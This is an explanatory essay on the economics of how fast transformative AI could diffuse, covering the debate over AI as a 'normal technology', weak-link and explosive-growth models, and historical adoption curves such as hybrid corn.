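# What limits how fast transformative AI could spread through the economy

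## The steps between a capable AI system and a changed economy

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed the idea in 2016. Forecasters often define it in measurable terms, as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast or automates a large part of all mental work, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Raising annual growth from 3% to 30% would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three.

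Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system could be able to do most jobs and still not qualify. There might be too few computers to run it on, the law might forbid its use, or firms might not have worked out what to do with it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more familiar term, usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and such a system could stay inside one company for years. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Wording alone can also shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

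How long the gap between a capable system and a changed economy would last is in dispute. Some expect decades, others a few years.

### From a language model to the legal system

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four steps: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Law illustrates all four well.

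Invention is the development of new AI methods and models, such as a language model that can read and write about law. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this score is very little evidence that it could do a lawyer's work, because the exam relies heavily on recall of legal knowledge, where language models are strongest, and hardly tests the skills of practice. It is easier to score a model on sorting requests by area of law, which has a right answer, than on preparing court filings, which doesn't have a single right answer. Yet automating filings is what would change the profession. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the same argument would apply to a newer model with a perfect score on the exam.

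Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods. A legal research product needs access to case law, a check that the cases it cites exist, and a way to keep each client's papers separate. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares this to social media, where recommender systems run on fairly general machine-learning models but still need roughly a million lines of other code. AI now writes a good deal of code, so that part of the work is getting faster. Finding out what lawyers need is harder to speed up, since much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down.

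Adoption is the decision of a person or organisation to use a technology. When a law firm buys an AI product, for example, a partner has to accept the cost and risk, and the lawyers have to learn when to trust its answers and when to look things up.

Diffusion is the rise of adoption across a whole population or economy. Here, that means the legal system, including other firms, courts, legal aid offices, and people who could never afford a lawyer. No single firm can remove the obstacles at this stage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that some rules forbid AI to give legal advice at all. Even wide use may not bring wide benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many motions, the judge has twice as much to read and the dispute ends no sooner. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025)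 name legal services as a field where competition turns productivity gains into this kind of arms race.

The stages overlap in practice. For example, lawyers complain about a product, its developers fix it, more firms buy it, and new complaints come in. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the delay to come from this loop, because each round depends on people doing real work. Within diffusion, they also distinguish changes in users' habits, which are slow but fairly predictable, from changes that many parties must agree on, which are much less certain and can stall for decades. Their example of the second kind is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the disadvantages of keeping it are clear.

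### Three meanings of speed

The speed of AI's spread can refer to any of three quantities. The first is the share of people or firms that use AI at all. The second is intensity of use, such as the share of working hours in which adopters use it. The third is the effect on output, which can stay close to zero even when the share of users is very high.

Most workers at a firm can adopt an AI product without raising the firm's output much if they use it for only a small share of their work. Suppose a firm has 100 lawyers who each work 40 hours a week, and 80 of them use a new AI research product for one hour a week. Adoption is 80%, but the product is used in only 80 of the firm's 4,000 weekly hours, or 2%. If the lawyers get 25% more done in those hours, the firm's output rises by 0.5%. Even that gain could vanish if the lawyers spend the saved time writing longer memos, or if their cases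 are waiting for a court date anyway.

Early American figures followed the same pattern. In August 2024, 40% of adults used generative AI, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay puts its share of work hours at 0.5% to 3.5%, and the corresponding gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Dividing the second range by the first gives a gain of 25% per hour of use at both ends. The productivity figure therefore seems to be calculated from hours of use and an assumed benefit per hour, and shouldn't count as a measurement of output.

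Availability is another separate step, and people often mistake it for use. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but many of them may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

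### Where the limits lie

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They expect it to have effects on that scale, but over decades, because each stage has its own speed limit. They write in the 2025 guide that many of the limits on what AI can do "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI that improves its own design does not remove them by doing so.

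Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of how safety limits slow AI development. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving and more driving supplied better data. But this took over two decades, because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. From talking to people in various industries, Narayanan and Kapoor also found that earlier software had already sped up the easy parts of many workflows, so AI often improves a step that wasn't the bottleneck. They doubt there will be a single moment of mass automation, because when a task becomes automatic, its price falls and people move on to work that is still scarce.

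It follows that news about models should not change anyone's view much. The two were puzzled when readers came round to their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and they say a breakthrough should not count against it either. That is consistent, but it means the thesis can be tested only by evidence about use, not by model releases. The words "should be" also matter because part of the thesis is advice about which limits a society ought to keep, and a society in a hurry might not follow it.

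The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published a few months later by the AI Futures Project. The group also produced *AI 2027*, whose authors include the writer and doctor Scott Alexander. In that scenario, AI comes to automate AI research within a few years. The group's largest disagreement is about what happens before diffusion starts. It expects AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that estimates based on today's systems no longer apply.

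They hold that the boldest adopters set the pace of diffusion, and that the AI labs, the government and the military matter most. They also think AI's generality changes how adoption works. In the 2010s, a hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis needed meetings, a contract, technicians and training courses, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion today can type the case into ChatGPT, whatever the hospital has decided. They reject hours of use as the measure of diffusion because brief use can have large effects. People spend only minutes a week on Amazon, for example, and an official could take a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session.

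Alexander and colleagues also claim that AI will help to remove the limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If self-driving cars needed two decades, they argue, it is probably because current AI learns poorly from small amounts of data, which could improve. They add that superintelligent systems could help their owners persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. They concede that factories and robots present more barriers, but think these can be overcome.

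The driving example seems to me to address only half the problem. An AI that learned to drive as quickly as a teenager would shorten the training, but regulators and the public would still want time to decide whether they trust a whole fleet of such cars, and that delay is what concerns Narayanan and Kapoor. The evidence from medicine is weak on both sides. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. These figures are so far apart that they very likely measure different things.

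If the adopters that matter are labs, governments and armies, AI could shift the global balance of power before it transforms the economy. Law firms, for example, might carry on much as before.

### The argument in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI's effects on the labour market had been slow, pointing to average growth and unemployment below 5%, but thought the risks were far from normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They acknowledged a limit to their own argument, which is that an attacker who uses AI to do harm does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect gradual economic change, but not gradual misuse.

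Narayanan seems to have narrowed the thesis in a July keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through AI that improves itself. The 2025 essay had made the stronger claim that the argument held even if progress in methods could be sped up without limit. Narayanan still maintains the main point, though, and denies that any milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

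By November, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani were founding a research organisation, STABL, to study bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues call the opposing view technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will remove every downstream obstacle, and attribute it to many heads of AI companies. That description is a little unfair to the AI Futures Project, given what the group concedes about factories. Sarma and colleagues put the case for speed more carefully, saying that very capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment, in which case the history of electricity is a poor guide. They also warn that the evidence may not settle the question gradually, because weak economic effects so far are consistent with both a slow technology and the early years of a transformative one.

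### Bottlenecks that move

A bottleneck is the input or step whose scarcity sets the pace of the whole process at a given time. Relieving one bottleneck usually exposes another. Imagine a litigation practice that can research 10 cases a month, draft the papers for 12, have partners review 15, and get 20 through the local court, so it finishes 10 a month. Suppose AI then triples the speed of research, later of drafting, and later still of review.

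| Cases per month | Before AI | Research tripled | Drafting tripled too | Review tripled too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Drafting | 12 | 12 | 36 | 36 |
| Partner review | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Court | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Cases finished** | **10** | **12** | **15** | **20** |

The first tripling raises output by only a fifth. After all three, the practice finishes twice as many cases, and neither its lawyers nor their software can raise that number further until the court changes. Adding judges at the start would not have raised output.

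Several things could limit how fast AI spreads through the economy. Chips, memory and electricity limit how many copies of a model can run at once, however capable it is. Data and experiments determine how quickly anyone can find out whether a new application works. Producing goods and buildings requires robots and factories, which have to be built first. Laws and safety approvals can delay a finished product, and an organisation that is allowed to use AI may still have to rearrange its work before it benefits. Competition between firms or countries might ease some of these constraints sooner than we would expect from history. The main constraint can also differ between industries at the same time. For example, a software company may be short of chips while a hospital is waiting for regulatory approval.

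Some of these are shortages of skill, which more capable AI can help fill by writing the connecting code, planning the factory or drafting the licence application. Others involve waiting or getting consent. A drug trial has to follow its patients for as long as the drug takes to show its effects, and a legislature sets its own schedule for voting. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials, which take years, then become the bottleneck. They start their analysis there, asking what stands in the way of testing drugs in computer simulations and how regulators might work differently. They too think the limit can be eased, but they expect that institutions will have to ease it, while the AI Futures Project expects much of the help to come from AI.

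## Why one slow step can hold back the whole economy

In the litigation practice, tripling the speed of legal research raised output by only a fifth, because drafting then limited output. The same thing can happen to a whole economy. Economists call tasks weak links when a product needs all of them, so the scarcest ones limit how much gets made. The idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

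Computers are the standard example. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now gives a person about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that electricity, antibiotics and the internet may all have been needed to sustain that rate.

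### The arithmetic of weak links

Suppose an economy makes a single final product out of many tasks. The usual formula for its output is

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i \, Y_i^{\frac{s-1}{s}}\right)^{\frac{s}{s-1}}$$

where $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and $\alpha_i$ is a fixed weight for how much that task matters. The elasticity of substitution, $s$, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions and only the slowest one counts, as in the litigation practice. At one or above, an unlimited supply of a single task is enough to make output unlimited. Weak links are the cases in between, with $s$ below one.

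When $s$ is 0.5, the formula works like the average speed of a journey. If a train ride takes up half of someone's travel time, making the train instantaneous halves the total time, and no improvement to the train can reduce it further.

Now let AI supply some tasks free and in unlimited quantity, and let $a$ be the share of all costs that went on those tasks beforehand. In competitive markets, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Because $s$ is below one, the exponent $(s-1)/s$ is negative, so the terms for the free tasks shrink to zero as their quantity grows. The sum therefore falls to $1-a$ of its old value. Raising that to the outer power gives the change in output:

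$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = (1-a)^{-\frac{s}{1-s}}$$

This holds if workers stay put, meaning that nobody who used to do the free tasks does anything else. Suppose instead that all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there. Those tasks used to have $1-a$ of the economy's resources and now have all of them, so each gets $1/(1-a)$ times as much. Output rises by that factor again, and the total gain becomes

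$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = (1-a)^{-\frac{1}{1-s}}$$

The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case.

| Share of costs that becomes free | s = 0.5, workers stay put | s = 0.5, workers move | s = 0.3, workers stay put | s = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| One third | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
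| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

The first row roughly matches software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. The second comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026). They note that about two thirds of GDP goes to labour and suppose that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely at a computer. With $s$ at 0.3, making all of that work free would raise GDP by only 19%.

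That figure assumes that workers stay in their current jobs, though it is often quoted as a sign of how little even spectacular AI would do. If they all moved to other work, the gain would be 78%. An accountant can't start rewiring buildings next week, and some accountants never will, so the lower figure is closer to the short-run gain and the higher one is an upper limit for the long run. Both figures also assume that the list of free tasks stays fixed, but free software would soon take over tasks that software doesn't do today.

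The value of $s$ matters at least as much. If it were 0.75, free cognitive work would more than triple output even if workers didn't move to other tasks. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 partly because studies of how easily firms swap capital for labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies count the switching of whole tasks from people to machines, so $s$, the elasticity between tasks, should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also cite computing's share of national income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% as computing became abundant. If computing could easily replace other things, that share should have risen.

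Under the same formula, if the output of one essential task falls towards zero, so does total output, however much there is of everything else. Jones concludes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because someone using AI to hack the financial system has to break only one link.

### Estimates for the next decade

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the lowest well-known forecast. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, AI would make the economy about 1% larger by his estimate and about 7% larger by theirs.

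Estimates of this kind multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the saving on each. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, cautions that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks, and that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. These points are reasonable for the near future, but they have little bearing on a system that can do most work, since the limited share is an input to the calculation.

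### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti studied how much past growth came from automation. In their model, either a person or a machine can do a given task, and a firm switches to the machine once it is no more expensive. The firm saves nothing at first, because the two costs are equal when it switches. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would have.

They measure growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Their central equation splits it in two:

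$$\text{productivity growth} = g_{\text{people}} + g_{\text{other}} + k\,(g_{\text{machines}} - g_{\text{people}})$$

The first two terms are the rate at which people get better at their tasks and the growth from other sources, such as better-quality products. The last term is the rate at which machines improve beyond that, multiplied by $k$, capital's share of income.

To fill in the equation, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines were doing in each decade, which no statistical agency publishes. They used Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed tasks that had been essential throughout the period and that a person could in principle do, then estimated how far each one was automated in different years. Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. For American private business, the estimated share was 33% in 1950, 55% in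 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

Automation makes labour more productive even if nobody gets better at anything, because the same workforce can concentrate on fewer tasks. With $s$ at 0.3, the measured rate of automation would produce an effect of 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% in the data. That leaves nothing to be explained by people getting better at their tasks or by other sources. The two economists find this plausible. They suggest that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

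In the next counterfactual, automation stops in 1950. Machines keep improving at their historical pace but never take on a new task. At least 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears. The tasks that machines already did become so cheap that they account for very little spending, capital's share of income drops from 42% to almost nothing, and output is limited by the tasks that people still do. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57% of the car industry's later productivity growth, and about half of the growth in retail and software.

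The 87% is uncertain, partly because it depends on $s$. It falls to 57% with $s$ at 0.1 and rises to 134% with $s$ at 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. The AI tool's count of tasks is a bigger problem. If the true rate of automation was half of what the tool reported, the machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the draft gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine their instructions and repeat the count many times. Repeating it would show how consistent the tool is, but wouldn't remove a bias that affects every count.

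*Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2023) supports the general idea, suggesting that American productivity growth has disappointed since the 1970s partly because innovation was so uneven across industries. An industry needs its suppliers to innovate too, so rapid progress in electronics alone isn't enough to bring similar progress elsewhere.

Making machines better at what they already do adds little to growth, which fits the view that AI will change the economy slowly. But growth has come from extending machines to new tasks, and a general-purpose AI would be good at that.

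### Two simulations

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks and raise output. They call this loop a flywheel. The weak links slow it down, and so does the fact that ideas become harder to find as they accumulate.

Their numbers have changed between drafts. In a February 2026 talk, they spoke of explosive growth arriving after 75 years, according to Balsinde's summary, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The March draft added a second, much faster simulation, and the charts in Jones's May talk are newer still.

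In the slower simulation, AI continues the historical pattern and machines keep their lead of 3.6 points a year. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075 in the March draft, and to 2.6% in the May charts. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration, or 15% higher in the May charts. For about 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever.

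In the faster simulation, every machine in the economy improves as quickly as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points a year. In the March draft, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the May charts, these figures are 7.3% and 13%. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible and only marks the point where the model stops being useful. Land and natural resources, for instance, would run short first.

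The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4%, about twice the actual rate, so the American economy was never on this path. The simulation is better read as an estimate of duration than as a forecast of dates. If machines everywhere began to improve like computers, the last weak links would take about 40 years to disappear.

Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the flywheel in one number. Below one, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, and above one it explodes. A simple approximation of it is

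$$\frac{0.5\% + 1.43 \times \text{automation rate}}{3\%}$$

where 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people, 1.43 is $1/(1-s)$, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. An automation rate of 1.7% gives almost exactly one, and a rate of 4% gives about two. So on these figures, the past seventy years sit right at the edge of explosive growth, and a slightly higher rate would tip the economy over. It would tip very slowly, however. For the question of how fast AI spreads, the time that the flywheel takes matters more than whether it finally runs away.

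### Models in which growth explodes sooner

The idea that full automation could make growth explode is older than this model. Charles Jones helped develop it in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), written with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, which treated AI as the latest stage of automation. The paper kept the productivity of people and machines constant within each task and assumed a pace at which machines took over. Growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but otherwise the sectors that are hardest to improve would hold it back. This is Baumol's cost disease, an old pattern in which spending shifts towards whatever resists automation. Jones and Tonetti's main addition was to replace the assumed rates with measured ones.

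Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth in 2023. The argument is that an economy can't easily turn extra output into extra people, but it can use that output to pay for more AI workers. Doubling the number of workers and machines should roughly double output even with no new ideas. Some of the added workers would be researchers who produce new ideas, so output should more than double. Reinvesting that output makes the next round of growth faster. Erdil and Besiroglu considered objections including regulation and production bottlenecks. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

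*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains a similar loop based on computing. Investment buys compute, more compute and better algorithms allow AI to do a larger share of tasks, and the added output pays for more investment. Users can change the model's inputs in an online simulator, so it is more a tool for comparing scenarios than a forecast. Jones and Tonetti list it and Erdil and Besiroglu's review among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth. They say such works show what is theoretically possible but don't measure how fast automation has actually progressed.

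*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) offers the sharpest contrast. It divides research into several sectors where progress in one can speed up work in another, so better software can speed up hardware research and vice versa. Higher output also funds more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity (infinite output in the model) within six years.

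The two models share most of their economics but give very different answers, six years and 40 years. Davidson and colleagues also allow for bottlenecks, and find that these don't prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. They start from software research that AI already does entirely, and leave aside whether a shortage of compute would slow it. Jones and Tonetti start from an economy that automates a few percent of its remaining tasks each year. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how quickly AI gets past the bottlenecks.

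### Redesigning the tasks

All of these calculations treat the list of tasks as given, but real firms can rearrange their work to need less of whatever is scarce. For example, if the local court limits how many cases a litigation practice can finish, the practice's clients might agree to send some disputes to private arbitration. The court's time would look irreplaceable when measured over a few months, but might not over ten years.

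*Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, which firms bundle into tasks and jobs. In this model, a chain is a run of neighbouring steps that AI can carry out without handing the work back to a person. The gains from improving AI are uneven. If AI can do the first and third steps of a job but not the second, someone has to take over in the middle, so the benefit is small. When AI becomes able to do the second step, all three join into one chain and both handovers disappear. An economist who used the benefit of the first two improvements to predict the benefit of the third would badly underestimate it.

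Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by defining tasks so broadly that new methods count as better ways to do an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Redesign therefore appears in their data as higher productivity and doesn't change $s$. The falling income share of computers also supports their answer, because firms had decades to reorganise around cheap computing, and doing so still didn't make other inputs much less necessary.

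That reply seems good for computers, which needed people to run them and could do only what they were programmed to do. It is weaker for AI that can help redesign the work itself. There is no direct evidence yet on the elasticity in that case, but an increase from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the gain from free cognitive work from 19% to 50%, even if workers didn't move to other work.

### Whether the past is a guide

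The most systematic criticism comes from Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Coey accepts the measurement of past growth but argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. He makes five suggestions:

- Innovation should go where the bottlenecks are. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas in reality companies have strong reasons to work on the scarce ones.
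- AI ideas should be separate from other ideas, since otherwise the model can't represent AI that improves itself.
- AI may change how research works, for instance by helping scientists to combine earlier findings, so the values that describe research in past decades may not last.
- AI agents could count as digital workers, with a stock that grows through its own investment.
- People and machines might do the hard tasks together, in which case better AI would also raise human productivity at them.

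Some theory supports the first point. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) studies an economy in which machines learn from data. In its model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, those with little data are scarce and hold back the economy. That scarcity also attracts capital to them, and the economy ends up fully automated. However, companies had the same incentive to automate scarce tasks between 1950 and 2023, so the measured rates of automation already include whatever they achieved.

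Coey wrote before the March draft. The draft's faster simulation partly answers his third point by showing what happens if AI breaks with the past. It doesn't answer his second, because it still has only one stock of ideas. Coey admits that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build, and quotes the economists' saying that "it takes a model to beat a model". Davidson and colleagues have now built a model that separates the kinds of research.

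Earlier machines improved at one task after another, but AI may be improving at many tasks at once. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an American government catalogue of occupations. Their more than 60,000 evaluations showed little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. AI was improving continuously at nearly all of them. Weak links persist longest when progress is uneven, as it was with electronics. If AI improves at all office work together, far fewer weak links will remain there. The study covers only text-based tasks, so it can't show whether progress in physical work keeps up.

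### The last human tasks

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, and negotiating a delicate business deal. In their model, if some tasks like these always need a person, almost all income eventually goes to labour, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year.

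Even so, a few tasks that can never be automated may not prevent a transformation. Suppose these tasks make up 5% of today's costs and everything else becomes free. With $s$ at 0.3, output would be 3.6 times as large if workers stayed in their current tasks, and about 70 times as large if they all moved to the tasks that can't be automated. An economy growing by 30% a year would need about 16 years to grow 70-fold. The remaining tasks therefore cap output at a high level, and the pace of growth until then depends on how quickly the other tasks are automated.

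If machines took over a constant 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share of tasks would take more than a century to fall from 19%, its level in 2023, to 3%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 44 years. Some critics expect it to happen much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a later draft that sets $s$ at 0.2, predicts that by about 2030 AI will outdo people at whichever of Jones's examples growth depends on. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster simulation. To bring the human share down to 3% between 2023 and 2030, machines would have to take over about 26% of the remaining tasks every year, six times the rate in the computer industry.

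Bayesian Investor argues for such a break on the grounds that AI became a general-purpose learner about a decade ago, while Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the change. It cites the research group METR, which has charted a rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It also expects the same trend in physical work, with general-purpose robots as good as a typical worker around the end of this decade. This extension to physical work is the weakest part of the argument, because METR's trend comes from cognitive tasks. Most of the remaining disagreement about growth depends on whether the trend also holds for robots.

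The same critic overstates the case in arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. If energy becomes the scarce input, the elasticity still determines how much a shortage of it reduces output. But that shortage could ease faster than a shortage of labour, because an economy can build power stations much more quickly than it can raise and train people.

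Jones expects the final effect to be large, with AI changing the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His evidence that this will happen slowly includes the long development of self-driving cars and the job market for radiologists. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

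## How quickly earlier technologies spread

Most successful technologies have spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again near saturation. Economists have measured this path for seeds, machines and communication networks over two centuries, and these measurements are the main evidence for expecting AI to take decades to spread.

### The S-curve and its two explanations

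The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

$$P(t) = \frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}$$

Here $P$ is the share of potential users who have adopted by year $t$, $K$ is the ceiling that the share approaches, $a$ shifts the curve earlier or later, and $b$ is the growth rate. Rearranging gives a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{P}{K-P} = a + bt$$

The left side is the natural logarithm of the ratio of those who have adopted to those who still will, and it rises by $b$ every year. It goes from −2.197 at 10% of the ceiling, where the ratio is 1 to 9, to +2.197 at 90%, where the ratio is 9 to 1. The difference is 4.39, so going from 10% to 90% takes $4.39/b$ years.

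With $b$ at 0.3, that is about 15 years, a common result. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites one study of 21 innovations that took 15 years on average and another of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years.

One explanation for the shape is that people learn about a technology from earlier users. Few people can pass on the news at the start, and few are left to hear it at the end. The logistic curve describes this process but can't start it, since with no users there is nobody to learn from. The marketing scholar Frank Bass solved the problem in 1969 by letting some people adopt on their own:

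$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1-F)$$

$F$ is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, $p$ is the yearly rate at which the others adopt unprompted, and $q$ measures how strongly existing users influence them. When $p$ is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve, with $q$ in place of $b$.

Suppose 1,000 firms will eventually adopt, $p$ is 0.02 and $q$ is 0.4. In the first year, 20 firms adopt. In the second, the remaining 980 adopt at a rate of 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 2.8%, which adds 27 more. The number of new adopters per year peaks at about 110 in the ninth year, when the total passes 500. If firms could try the technology without preparation, and this raised $p$ to 0.08, the total would pass 500 in the fifth year.

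The other explanation is that each adopter waits until the technology is profitable, which happens sooner for some than for others. If the price of a farm machine falls steadily, the few largest farms buy it first, then the many medium-sized ones, and finally the few smallest. Adoption follows an S-curve even if every farmer knows everything about the machine from the start.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, reviews two explanations for why people adopt a technology late. In the epidemic model, they don't yet know about it, while in the probit (or rank) model, they are waiting for it to pay. If ignorance causes the delay, a technology as famous as AI should spread quickly. If people are waiting for AI to pay, the speed depends on how fast it improves and gets cheaper.

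### Corn, coal and breweries

American farmers began to plant hybrid corn on a large scale in the 1930s. Hybrid seed, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines, yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary seed. In the classic study of how technologies spread, *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids. According to *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021), the data covered 132 districts in 31 states, and the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in each district.

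*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids reached 10% of corn acreage in parts of Iowa in 1936, but not until after 1948 in parts of Alabama. Most of that delay came from a lack of suitable seed rather than from Alabama's farmers. Hybrids that grew well in Iowa didn't suit the South, so breeders had to develop separate strains for each area, and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most. Good hybrids for the South only began to appear in the mid-1940s.

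Once farmers could buy suitable seed, adoption of hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years to go from 10% to 90%. Griliches found that the speed depended largely on profit. Farmers with higher yields had more to gain, since a 20% increase adds ten bushels to an acre that used to produce 50 but only four to an acre that produced 20. Profit also explained much of the variation in the share of acreage that eventually switched to hybrids. Nearly all of the Corn Belt's acreage was under hybrids by 1959, while the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota levelled off at 30 to 60%.

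Farmers also needed time to learn whether the seed was any good. They were doubtful, and almost none planted their whole acreage with it the first time. Griliches compared this learning to statistical sampling, in which a large difference shows up after a few trials, while a small or variable one takes many more.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread among firms in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing, and the railways. All but one of the innovations required heavy new equipment. According to Stokey, it took between 0.9 and 15 years for half of the large firms in an industry to adopt an innovation, with an average of 7.8 years.

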